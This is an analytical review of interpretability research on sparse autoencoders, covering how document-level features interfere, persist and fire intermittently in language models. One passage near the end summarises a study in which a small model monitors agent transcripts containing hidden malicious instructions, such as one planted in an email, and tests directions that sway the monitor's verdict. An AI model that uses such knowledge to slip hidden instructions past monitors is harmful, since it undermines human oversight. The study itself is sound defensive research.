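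Training on averages does not always improve on pooling afterwards. Wang and colleagues encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields and measured what share of each paper's ten nearest neighbours came from the same field. The share was 66.7% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with its codes averaged over tokens, 66.6% for Mean-Chunk and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk. For this purpose, averaging before or after encoding made no difference, and Cross-Chunk's gain came from training the SAE to predict a neighbouring passage. Pooling afterwards also keeps the code for every token, so a researcher who finds a latent for French in the pooled code can see where it was active.

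## Whether persistent activity makes interference worse

Persistence can make interference worse mainly because averaging over a passage does not remove interference from another document-level feature. Averaging removes details that change from word to word, but this interference stays the same throughout the passage. Persistence does not by itself make two features active at the same token more often.

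### Overlap at a single token

If two independent document-level features are each active on a share $p$ of tokens, they are both active on a share $p^2$ of tokens, and those tokens are concentrated in a few documents, as in the example of French contracts. Two independent token-level features with the same frequencies would overlap just as often, but the overlaps would be scattered across the corpus.

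Features overlap more often when they share a cause. Suppose that 1% of documents contain Python code, 1% are software documentation, and each property has a feature that is active on every token of its documents. If the properties are independent, the features overlap on 0.01% of tokens. If half of the Python documents are also software documentation, they overlap on 0.5%, 50 times as often.

The effect of a shared cause depends on within-document density. Both features in the table have a corpus frequency of 0.9%. In the last two rows, they apply to the same documents, and each is active at random tokens within them.

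| Documents where the features apply | Density within them | Tokens with both active |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | any | 0.0081% |
| The same 45% of documents | 2% | 0.018% |
| The same 1% of documents | 90% | 0.81% |

Document-level features that share a cause therefore overlap far more than token-level features that share one. If the features are independent within the document, long unbroken runs of activity produce the same overlap as scattered activity of equal density.

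### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways features can interfere. Suppose features A and B are each either on or off, and their directions have length one and an overlap of $c$. Measuring the activation along A's direction then gives one of four possible readings.

| Active features | Reading along A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| B only | $c$ |
| A only | 1 |
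| A and B | $1 + c$ |

In alternating interference, only one of the features is present, and the model has to distinguish a reading of $c$ from a reading of 1, which it can do with a threshold between the two values. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to treat $1 + c$ the same as 1. This is harder because the response must rise between $c$ and 1 and then level off, whereas the usual activation functions in transformers keep rising.

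For rare independent features, alternating interference occurs at a rate roughly proportional to $p$, and simultaneous interference at a rate of $p^2$. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so as features become rarer, alternating interference stays in proportion to the benefit while simultaneous interference becomes negligible. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether a model uses superposition. Persistence changes neither rate, which agrees with the shuffling argument.

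Another proposed reason why document-level features may be hard to store in superposition is that their strength may behave more like a continuous quantity. A model can detect the phrase "social security" from two tokens, and the feature's strength differs clearly depending on whether the phrase is present. But the model may have to detect French from many small clues, so a weak activation could mean either weak evidence of French or interference from a strong, unrelated feature.

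Document-level features can also make other features easier to separate. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If the model already represents which kind of text it is processing, later layers can use that information to distinguish which of the two features made a neuron active. Quirke and colleagues suspected that the German neuron has a similar role.

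### Correlated features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested co-activation directly, using correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In the correlated sets, a single random draw decided whether all the features in a set were zero, so they were always on together. In the anticorrelated sets, at most one feature could be active at a time.

When the network stored two pairs of features in two dimensions, it gave the features in a pair perpendicular directions if they were correlated and opposite directions if they were anticorrelated. Opposite directions suit features that are never active together, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension.

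With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network could not make every pair perpendicular, so it placed partners side by side, where activity in one increased the reading of the other. When features were active more often, some pairs merged, meaning that the network represented their sum along one direction and lost the difference between them. No pairs merged when features were active on up to about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged at 25%. Most document-level features are much rarer than 5%, but these thresholds come from six features in two dimensions and may not hold elsewhere.

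A larger experiment represented two sets of 10 correlated features in 10 dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. If language models do the same, the features of a Python program could have little interference with each other, even though their directions overlap with those of features of romance novels. Elhage and colleagues suggest that methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds only perpendicular directions, might then be reliable within one kind of text.

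### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced these artificial sets with correlations from real text. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into records of one line or paragraph each. They turned each block of 20 successive records into a vector with one feature for each of 10,000 common words, set to one if the word appeared in the block and zero if it didn't. They then trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues had used on about 1.6 million of these vectors.

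The network computes its reconstruction of feature $i$ by applying a ReLU to

$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i.$$

If $w_i$ has length less than one, the first term is too small to reproduce the feature, but related words can supply the rest through the second term. If the data vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions, the best network without a ReLU reconstructs them exactly. After subtracting averages, the interference is then $(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2) f_i$, which is the part missing from the first term.

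In the trained network, for example, the reconstruction of "Christmas" was 0.2 instead of 1 when it was the only word in the input. In ordinary text, words such as "December" and "Day" raised this value, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". "Beatles" had a reconstruction score near zero in isolation, but its $R^2$ in real text was above 0.5.

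Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, encourages such sharing. If the network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each feature's direction needs a length of about one, so the sum of squared weights is about equal to the number of features represented. The best linear solution has a sum equal to the number of dimensions, which is about a tenth as large with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions.

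The experiments are consistent with this account. In two-dimensional plots, word directions clustered by subject in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

The trained networks used both strategies. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with a score above 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. The ReLU and a negative bias also prevented many false readings of a word in texts that contained only the words it usually appears with.

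Longer blocks had more active words, but it took fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance. A linear readout also recovered more of the network's reconstruction. A language model's rising intrinsic dimension might suggest that it likewise represents more properties late in a document. Even if it does, harmful interference need not rise in proportion.

The study examines co-activation and doesn't isolate persistence. Neighbouring blocks can share 19 of their 20 records, so most words persist from one sample to the next, but the loss treats each sample separately. If the researchers assigned blocks to the training and validation sets at random, many validation blocks were near copies of training blocks, which could raise the scores for rare words.

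Helpful interference can also cause errors with document-level features. If the direction for software documentation partly aligns with the direction for Python, the Python reading would be too high throughout a manual for another language. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of features and the training objective. The general case has not been solved in theory. *The Persian Rug* (2024) solves a toy model by using its symmetries, but leaves correlated data for future work.

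### Interference in an average over tokens

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to 400 tokens, and a later layer measures the result along one feature's direction. A second feature has an overlap of 0.05 with that direction, has a strength of 1 when active, and is active on 1% of tokens in the corpus. It contributes 0.05 times the share of the 400 tokens on which it is active. Its expected contribution is 0.0005, whether or not its activity persists across tokens.

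Its standard deviation depends on how the activity is distributed. If the feature is active at independently chosen tokens, the standard deviation is

$$0.05\,\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{400}} \approx 0.00025.$$

If it is either active on all 400 tokens or on none, the division by 400 disappears:

$$0.05\,\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.005.$$

This is 20 times as large, because 20 is the square root of 400. For patterns in between, let $\rho(\tau)$ be the correlation between the feature's activity at tokens $\tau$ apart. The variance of the average over $n$ tokens is the one for independent tokens multiplied by

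$$1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{n-1}\Big(1 - \frac{\tau}{n}\Big)\rho(\tau).$$

| Activity of the interfering feature | Standard deviation of the average | Relative to independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each token | 0.00025 | 1 |
| Two-state chain with 100-token runs | 0.0030 | 12 |
| On for whole documents | 0.0050 | 20 |

With whole-document activity, 99% of documents have no interference from this feature, and the other 1% have the full 0.05, which averaging does not reduce. With independent activity, a typical document has about four active tokens, so the interference in the average is tiny.

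Persistent interference is most harmful when a later layer has to detect a brief feature from an average over a long passage. A feature of strength 1 that is active on only 4 of the 400 tokens has an average strength of 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 interference. A document-level feature of the same strength still averages 1, which is 20 times the interference.

Several document-level features can interfere at once. With 1,000 independent features like this one, about 10 would be active in a typical document. The standard deviation of their combined interference between documents would be about 0.16, compared with 0.008 if their activity were independent at each token.

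These figures depend on the head spreading its attention evenly. With unequal weights $a_t$ that add up to 1, the average is equivalent to an even average over only $1/\sum_t a_t^2$ independent tokens. If half of the attention goes to one token, that number is less than 4, and persistence at most doubles the standard deviation. The figures also require an overlap of 0.05 after the head applies its matrix $W_V$, which can increase or decrease the overlap.

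Gibson found heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention broadly. But the vectors those heads receive contain no information about context, so they don't yet include features for the language or genre of the text. The example depends on broad heads in later layers, and Gibson's result doesn't show how common those are.

How much interference reaches the next layer also depends on whether neurons or attention act first. If neurons first detect the feature at each token, with a threshold above 0.05, they remove the interference before attention averages it. If attention averages the original directions first, the interference from a persistent feature reaches the next layer in full.

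### Cancelling a constant offset

A constant error is easier to correct than a random one. If the French feature raises another feature's reading by 0.05 at every token of a French text, a model that represents French could subtract 0.05. With directions of length one and an overlap of $c$, it could do this by measuring along $w_i - c\,w_F$ instead of $w_i$, where $w_F$ is the direction for French:

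$$(w_i - c\,w_F) \cdot w_F = c - c = 0.$$

The reading of feature $i$ itself falls only from 1 to $1 - c^2$, or 0.9975 in this example.

The correction works well for a few features but not for all of them at once. Shi and colleagues show that, for $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $m$ dimensions, the best linear readout has a total error of at least $d - m$ times the variance of one feature. With 10,000 features and 768 dimensions, that readout leaves at least 92% of the total variance unexplained. A model could use such corrections for its most common or important document-level features, but it would still need sparsity and a nonlinear readout for the rest.

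Choosing a different direction in this way would also cancel interference from a brief feature, but persistence allows a further correction that uses earlier tokens. If a French feature has been active for the last 100 tokens, the average reading over those tokens contains the offset, so subtracting this average from the current reading removes it. A feature that has just become active would then stand out more.

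This second method can harm other document-level features. If a feature is weakly active throughout a text, at a strength of 0.05, its reading looks exactly like constant interference, so subtracting the earlier average would remove the feature along with the error. The model would need other evidence, such as that the text is in French, to tell the feature from interference.

The reconstruction test by Luo and colleagues suggests that a little of what an SAE misses can be predicted from earlier tokens. But they didn't test how much of it was interference between features, or whether the language model itself uses earlier tokens to correct for it.

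### Recovering features from several tokens

Persistence may also make it easier to identify the active features. A single activation vector can have more than one explanation. Consider four directions in three dimensions:

$$w_1 = (1,0,0),\quad w_2 = (0,1,0),\quad w_3 = (0,0,1),\quad w_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}(1,1,-1).$$

If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the activation is $(1,1,0)$. Features 3 and 4, with strengths 1 and $\sqrt 3$, produce the same vector. Now suppose features 1 and 2 remain active at the next token, with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is $(2,1,0)$, which no combination of features 3 and 4 can produce. If the same pair was active at both tokens, it must have been features 1 and 2.

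A theorem from signal processing, on sparse recovery from multiple measurements, generalises this example. Let the columns of $Y$ be the activations at several tokens, so that $Y = WF$, where $W$ contains the feature directions and $F$ their strengths at each token. Suppose that the same $k$ features, at most, account for all the tokens. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest number of directions in $W$ that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. Then only one set of strengths with at most $k$ active features can produce $Y$ if

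$$2k < \sigma - 1 + \mathrm{rank}(Y).$$

The rank is the number of independent directions among the activations. If two different solutions, each with at most $k$ features, produced the same activations $Y$, the directions they use would be linearly dependent and would together span at least $\sigma - 1 $ dimensions. The spaces spanned by the two solutions could then share at most $2k - (\sigma - 1)$ dimensions. Under the condition, this is less than $\mathrm{rank}(Y)$, so the shared part is too small to contain $Y$, and the two solutions cannot both exist.

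For directions in general position in $m$ dimensions, $\sigma = m + 1$. The activations at a single token have rank 1, so the theorem guarantees recovery of up to $m/2$ active features. If the activations across tokens have rank $k$, the number of active features, it guarantees recovery of up to $m - 1$, nearly twice as many.

Repeating the same activation does not increase the rank. If features 1 and 2 kept equal strengths for 400 tokens, every vector would be a multiple of $(1,1,0)$ and the ambiguity would remain. The gain requires the same features to stay active while their relative strengths change. An exactly constant document-level feature would be easy to predict but would provide no new information to resolve the ambiguity.

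Real text doesn't meet the theorem's main assumption, because token-level features change from token to token. In the earlier example of 8 lasting features and 12 new ones at each token, a 100-token passage has 1,208 active features, more than the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations. To apply the theorem, someone would have to treat the brief features as noise, but the theorem covers only exact measurements.

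The theorem also assumes that the feature directions are already known, which they aren't when training an SAE. And with 20 active features in 768 dimensions, directions in general position would meet the condition at a single token, so in principle one activation is enough. The hard part is finding the right features with a simple encoder and noisy activations. Shi and colleagues explain that, at a single token, decoding with one fixed linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to that number. Using several tokens might narrow this gap, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

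### Toy models with features that last

A limited search of preprints found no toy model of superposition that varies how long features stay active while keeping their frequency fixed. The closest model is the recurrent network by Sharma and colleagues, described earlier. According to Shi and colleagues, this network must store both which feature was active and how long ago. With a two-dimensional memory, the solutions studied kept five features with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at a delay of two steps, and one at longer delays.

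The inputs in that model are independent over time, so a feature is active at two given steps with probability $p^2$. If the inputs persisted, this probability would be $p$ times the chance that the feature was still active at the later step. With $p = 1\%$ and a 99% chance of continuing, a feature would be active at both of two adjacent steps 0.99% of the time instead of 0.01%. Persistence can therefore raise co-activation in a memory that combines several steps, because a feature's current activity overlaps with the record of its earlier activity. This could help or harm the network, depending on whether the overlapping signals reinforce the correct output.

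Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict, at each position in a 512-token window, which words had appeared so far. Each target therefore stayed on once its word had occurred. The directions for words again formed clusters by subject, and the months formed a circle. They had no matching task with brief targets, so this result doesn't show what persistence contributed. Cagnetta and Acevedo's synthetic sequences also contained lasting variables, but they measured correlations between activations and did not examine how feature directions overlap.

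A direct test would be to train the same network on two datasets, one with brief features and one with persistent ones, that match in feature frequency and in co-activation at each token. The loss would have to depend on several tokens together. For instance, the network could be trained to reconstruct each feature's average over 400 tokens. For features of equal frequency, this average would have 400 times as much variance if the features lasted for whole documents than if they were brief. A linear network with too few dimensions, trained on a mix of both kinds, would therefore keep the persistent features and drop the brief ones. It is an open question whether a network with a ReLU would also give persistent features directions that overlap less.

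## Whether intermittent firing comes from the dictionary or the model

A latent that researchers describe by a property of a whole text, such as its subject, is often active on only a few scattered tokens of that text. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give this as one reason for averaging over a turn. They remark that latents for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly, but they give no counts. Bhalla and colleagues illustrate the pattern mainly with plots of a few passages. It is therefore unclear how common intermittent firing is, but there are at least four possible explanations for it:

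- The sparsity penalty switches the latent off wherever the property's signal is weak.
- The dictionary divides the property among several latents, each tied to particular tokens in that context.
- The model stores context mainly at some positions, such as punctuation marks.
- The description is wrong, and the latent never tracked a property of the whole text.

### A cut-off for weak activity

Suppose that a latent's direction has length one, that no other active latent overlaps with it, and that the activation vector at some token has a projection $p$ along it. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best value $z$ for the latent minimises

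$$(p - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \geq 0.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = p - \lambda/2$. If $p$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best $z$ is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent is on only where the projection exceeds 0.5.

| Token | Projection $p$ | Best value $z$ | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | on |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | off |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | on |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | off |

The property is present at all four tokens, and its strongest signal is less than twice its weakest, but the latent switches on or off at every step. Whether the latent is on or off has very little effect on the loss. At the first token, for example, turning it on reduces the loss only from 0.36 to 0.35.

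BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but the fixed threshold they apply after training is a similar cut-off. With a threshold of 0.5 and an encoder that measures only the projection, the four tokens give 0.6, 0, 0.7 and 0. The gaps are in the same places, but the jumps are larger.

Lowering the threshold of a trained SAE would test this explanation. At 0.35, the latent in the example is active on all four tokens. If projections in unrelated text rarely exceed 0.35, the lower threshold fills the gaps without causing many false activations.

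### A property divided among several latents

The sparsity penalty can also favour a single latent for French nouns over separate latents for French and for nouns, as an earlier example showed. Bricken and colleagues found similar combined latents in their one-layer model, such as one for the word "the" in mathematical text. Someone who saw only the strongest activations of a French-noun latent might label it "French text" and then wonder why it doesn't activate on French verbs.

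Lowering the threshold would not help in the earlier example, where the latent points halfway between perpendicular directions for French and for nouns. If English words also combine a language direction with a word-class direction, the latent's projection is about 1.41 on French nouns and 0.71 on both other French words and English nouns. Any threshold low enough to include the other French words would therefore include English nouns. If 1% of the text is French, the rest is English, and 10% of the words in each language are nouns, English nouns outnumber the other French words by 11 to 1.

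This explanation fits the topic groups that Luo and colleagues identified, whose members follow a subject better together than alone. The researchers could label each member by the words on which it was most often active, which suggests that the subject is spread over latents for particular words.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues is harder to interpret. They let a latent's past activity add the directions of eight other latents to a later reconstruction. The eight latents with the most similar directions improved the reconstruction more than the eight that were most often active nearby. The nearby ones did only slightly better than random latents whose directions overlapped equally. In the French example, the latents for nouns and verbs have an overlap of 0.5, so a divided property could produce this result. But a single lasting feature could too, because similar directions can partly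 substitute for its own. Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation.

### Context stored at punctuation

If a model represented the subject of a text only at commas and full stops, even a perfect dictionary would show gaps at all other tokens. Some evidence suggests that models store more context at such positions. Der and colleagues cite *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) for the finding that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, beyond what other positions contain. Luo and colleagues summarise *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) and *Information integration in large language models is gated by linguistic structural markers* (Liu and Ding, 2025) as showing that function-like tokens can carry substantial context and that structural markers integrate information across sentences.

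The evidence from latents is the earlier finding that slow ones favour punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones nouns. Luo and colleagues divided the latents of a Persistent SAE into five groups by their learned memory. For each group and each type of word, they calculated

$$U = \frac{P(\text{word type} \mid \text{a latent in the group is active})}{P(\text{word type})}.$$

A value above 1 means the group is active on that type of word more often than the type's frequency in the corpus would predict.

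The preference for punctuation does not show that the model stores context only there. If punctuation makes up 12% of tokens and $U$ is 1.5, punctuation accounts for 18% of the group's activity, and the other 82% occurs elsewhere. In Pythia-160M, most latents in the slowest fifth also lose more than half of their state by the next token, so they are slow only relative to the other latents.

The result might also come from the Persistent SAE's training. Its decoder uses a state that carries over from earlier tokens, so the encoder can update a lasting latent at one token and let the state carry it through the next few. Punctuation may be a convenient place for such updates. A standard SAE has no such state, so repeating the analysis on its latents, with groups based on the persistence ratio instead of learned memory, would show whether the preference for punctuation exists without this incentive.

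In a TopK SAE, intermittent firing could have a third cause. Only a fixed number of latents can be active on each token, and at nouns other latents may crowd out the lasting ones, even if the model represents the property equally strongly everywhere. A BatchTopK encoder with a fixed threshold has no such limit per token, so direct competition can't explain Luo and colleagues' result. The encoder could still have learned to respond less strongly at nouns.

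Storage at punctuation probably doesn't explain intermittent firing in language features. The German neuron in Pythia 70M is above its threshold on at least 94% of the sampled German tokens, and far fewer of those tokens are punctuation. A standard SAE trained on the same layer could be compared directly with the neuron. If the SAE's German latent had gaps where the neuron stayed active, the dictionary would be responsible for them.

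### Descriptions that are too broad

Most descriptions of latents come from a language model that reads the passages where a latent is most active. If all the passages are about the climate, "climate" is a natural label, even for a latent that responds only to climate vocabulary and so should be inactive on "the".

Luo and colleagues' examples of slow latents suggest that intermittent firing is common. Seven of the ten descriptions refer to "terms" or "phrases" rather than whole texts. In the passage for a latent on weather and climate, the highlighted words are "global warming" and "El Niño weather phenomenon". These latents probably fire through much of an article on their subject, but only at the relevant words.

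A latent can also change with a part of the text that its label doesn't describe. When Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of Temporal SAE latents, they noticed a periodic pattern that followed the answer options in a multiple-choice biology question. A latent labelled "biology" would appear to switch on and off, although it was accurately following the question's layout.

Some labels are too vague to test. In another analysis, Bhalla and colleagues compared chatbot answers that human raters chose with answers they rejected. The Temporal SAE latent with the largest average difference was labeled "varied text concepts", which is too vague to predict which tokens should activate it.

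### The signal at silent tokens

The explanations imply different activation vectors at tokens where a latent is off. The table compares them using the persistence ratio, which measures how much later activations in a document still point along the latent's direction. All four rows assume that 1% of documents have the property. The first row uses the four projections from the threshold example, and the second uses the French-noun latent with ten equally common word classes. The third is for a property that appears only at punctuation, and the fourth is for a latent that responds to vocabulary making up 5% of an article.

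| Cause of the gaps | Share of tokens where the latent is on | Persistence ratio at long distances | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal below the cut-off | 50% | 0.83 | Fills the gaps |
| Property divided among latents | 10% | 0.52 | Adds mostly false activations |
| Property stored at punctuation | 12% | about 0.12 | Does not fill the gaps |
| Description too broad | 5% | about 0.05 | Does not fill the gaps |

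In the curve that Luo and colleagues fitted to natural documents, the median ratio after 512 tokens is about 14% of its value one token after activation. This is lower than a weak signal or a divided property would produce in these examples. But the median covers all sufficiently active latents, most of which probably represent something brief. The median would be more informative if it covered only latents whose descriptions name a property of a whole text.

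Even then, the ratio is an average. A value of 0.4 could mean that every later token keeps 40% of the signal, or that 40% of tokens keep all of it and the others none. In the first case, the model represents the property throughout and the cut-off hides it. In the second, the model's own signal is intermittent. Researchers could distinguish these cases by plotting the projections at all the silent tokens of the relevant documents and comparing them with projections in other documents.

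Dictionaries trained differently provide indirect evidence that the signal is often present. In the high-level latents of Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE, the ratio of fast to slow variation was about half that of a comparable Matryoshka SAE. The Temporal SAE's encoder has no memory, so the information needed for steadier activity must have been in the individual vectors. This doesn't prove that a single feature of the model was steady, because a latent can also become smoother by combining several features.

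Der and colleagues found something similar with their nested SAE, in which half of the latents must also reconstruct turn averages. When they encoded single tokens and added up each latent's activity over a turn, about 99% of the 128 latents with the highest totals came from that half. This shows that an encoder without memory can make such latents the most active over a turn, but not that they fire continuously, since a few strong bursts could also produce a high total.

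For language, these results and the German neuron suggest that any gaps are more likely to come from the dictionary than from the model. For topics, many gaps may occur because the latents respond to vocabulary and their labels are too broad. The evidence on punctuation suggests that context tends to be strongest there, but not that it is stored only there.

### Explanation scores for slow latents

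Slow latents are harder to explain than fast ones, as measured by the usual automatic test. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a short explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activity in new passages. They scored how well the predictions matched the actual activity.

| Latents | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slow | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | 0.93 | 0.89 |
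| Temporal SAE, high-level | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK SAE, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The test used the Persistent SAE's new activations rather than the states that build up over many tokens. Luo and colleagues themselves describe this as a mismatch between a lasting representation and a single-token test.

The choice of test tokens can greatly change how accurate an explanation appears. Suppose a latent is active on 20% of French tokens and nowhere else, and its explanation is "French text". A judge following this explanation predicts activity on every French token. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the judge is always right if the inactive tokens come from other languages, but right only half the time, no better than guessing, if they come from French passages.

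Wang and colleagues score whole 128-token passages instead. For each latent, a judge sees four passages in which it is active and four in which it is not. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that match the explanation and $r^-$ is the share of inactive passages that do not, the score is

$$\frac{2\, r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

The latent that is active on 20% of French tokens would do well on this test, because almost every French passage of that length would contain at least one activation. If it were active on a random 1% of French tokens, about 72% of French passages would contain an activation, and some of the remaining French passages might appear among the inactive passages.

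Scoring whole passages suits a document-level feature better, but it can't detect intermittent firing, since a latent with many gaps can score as well as one with none. Scoring single tokens detects the gaps but gives a low score to an explanation that describes the text correctly. Evaluating slow latents therefore requires both scores. The low token-level score also shows that people cannot easily predict when these latents will receive new activity.

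### Results that conflict between papers

Bhalla and colleagues found that high-level latents are smoother than low-level ones on Pythia-160M, but Luo and colleagues could not reproduce this. Both groups trained their Temporal SAEs on the same layer, with the same dictionary size, sparsity budget and share of high-level latents. In the table, lower scores mean smoother latents.

| | High-level | Low-level | All latents |
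|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The Pythia figures in the two papers differ by too much for rounding to explain, and Luo and colleagues give an uncertainty of only 0.01 for each of theirs. They may have swapped the two labels by mistake. The score for all latents offers a rough check, because it should be an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by how many latents in each group are active in a text. On Pythia, the figures from Bhalla and colleagues imply that about 63% of active latents are high-level. Those from Luo and colleagues imply 29% as printed, or 71% with the labels swapped. The Gemma figures imply 40% in both papers. Swapping the labels would bring the two Pythia results closer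 together, but 29% could also be right, so the check is inconclusive.

The training losses also differ. Bhalla and colleagues weight reconstruction by the high-level latents and reconstruction by the full dictionary equally, while Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues weight them 0.2 and 0.8. Reducing the weight on high-level reconstruction should give the contrastive term more influence over those latents and make them smoother, but Luo and colleagues found the opposite. Luo and colleagues also used a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text.

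The score itself may contribute, because it does not adjust for the typical size of a latent's values. If two latents each switch on once and stay on, one at a value of 2 and the other at 1, the first scores twice as high. High-level latents could therefore score worse just because their values are larger.

Measures that don't depend on a latent's size would help, but they can disagree too. Bhalla and colleagues' high-level latents do clearly better than those of a Matryoshka SAE on the comparison of fast with slow variation mentioned above, but their Fourier version of it gave nearly equal scores, 0.75 and 0.77. Running the published code for both papers on one set of texts, with several measures, would be the best way to resolve the conflict.

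A second conflict concerns Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that splits activations into predictable and new parts. Lubana and colleagues found that it explained as much variance in web text as a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B. When Luo and colleagues trained it, it explained 62%, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. Their version may have been undertrained, since its attention layer had about 1.07 billion weights and it received about 500 million training tokens, half as many as in the original experiments. It also used TopK for the new part, and Lubana and colleagues had found TopK less stable than BatchTopK in some runs on another model.

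### What training rewards

Each of the newer dictionaries does best on tests that resemble its training objective.

| Dictionary | What its training rewards | A test it does well on | A test it does less well on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Similar codes at neighbouring tokens | Identifying which question a token came from | Share of latents for general concepts, where it did no better than BatchTopK |
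| Persistent SAE | Past activity that helps reconstruct later tokens | Smoothness of slow states | Explaining the new activity of slow latents |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Reconstructing the average of a turn | Describing a turn as a whole | Predicting the size of an intervention's effect |
| Cross-Chunk SAE | Predicting the neighbouring passage | Matching passages from one document | Steering, where Mean-Chunk did better |

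The training objectives of these SAEs still capture information beyond the exact task they reward. Temporal SAEs and Persistent SAEs receive no subject labels, yet both make a text's subject easier to read from a small part of the code. Cross-Chunk SAEs also gave the best results when Wang and colleagues transferred classifiers to new domains.

But these tests measure what information can be read from a code. The subject of a text affects so many of its words that almost any training objective favouring information that persists across many tokens should capture it. A probe can detect the subject whether or not the model uses the corresponding direction. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing that direction and measuring the effect on the model's output.

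### Evidence from steering and intervention

Steering experiments are weak evidence about persistence, because the result hardly depends on when a latent is naturally active. Bhalla and colleagues encode an activation, raise one latent to a chosen strength, decode the result and add back the SAE's original error. At high strengths, this amounts to adding a large multiple of the latent's decoder direction. Two dictionaries with the same decoder would therefore steer almost identically, even if a latent was continuously active in one and had many gaps in the other. Wang and colleagues' steering results have the same limitation.

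The better steering may be real, but the choice of latents means it can't be credited to persistence alone. Bhalla and colleagues attribute it to high-level latents, which they describe as the first 20% of the dictionary, or roughly the first 3,300 entries. If the numbers in their list of steered latents follow that order, at least seven of those latents are low-level, including the ones for vaccines, smells and psychological concepts. One latent in the high-level range is described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which share their opening letters but not a subject.

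The most relevant causal experiment is in Luo and colleagues' case study on monitoring AI agents. Gemma-2-2B, the monitor, read transcripts of a Llama 3.3 70B agent at work. Some transcripts contained a malicious instruction, hidden for example in an email, that the agent had not carried out. Each transcript ended with a question about whether to flag it, and the monitor answered yes or no.

To build a direction for each kind of SAE code, Luo and colleagues trained a probe to detect the instruction at its last token. They took the 128 latents that mattered most to the probe and added up their decoder directions, weighted by the probe. They then added the resulting vector $v$ to the monitor's activation $x$ at the final token of the question, once with a positive sign and once with a negative one. If $s$ is the monitor's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the effect is

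$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ makes the added vector 10% as long as the activation. Taking the difference removes any disturbance that is the same in both directions.

The direction from slow latents had the largest effect, which stayed positive even when the question came 350 tokens after the instruction. Directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects. Luo and colleagues did not refit the direction at each distance, so it had to represent the same thing in later contexts.

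This is good evidence that the direction can influence the monitor's answer, but weaker evidence that the monitor normally uses these latents to retain the instruction. The intervention changes only one token at the end, after the period in which the information had to persist. It also doesn't change any latent's state, because the states exist only in the dictionary.

The direction might also make the monitor more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Asking the monitor something unrelated, such as whether the transcript mentions a hotel, would test this. It would also be useful to compare the direction with one from a probe on the raw activations, without an SAE. The slow direction combined 128 of only 164 latents, while the fast one used 128 of 8,192, so the two differ in selectivity as well as timescale.

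Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model depends on it. Here, the experiment would remove the slow directions from every token between the instruction and the question. If the monitor then became worse at recognising malicious transcripts, but not at answering other questions, that would show it depends on those directions for this task.

Der and colleagues scored how much of the model's computation passes through an SAE's latents, which comes closer to measuring what the model uses. The turn-averaged SAE described turns best but scored lowest, so it gave the least complete account of how the model processed them. The scores cover one model and rely on gradients, which approximate the effect of small changes.

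### Missing controls

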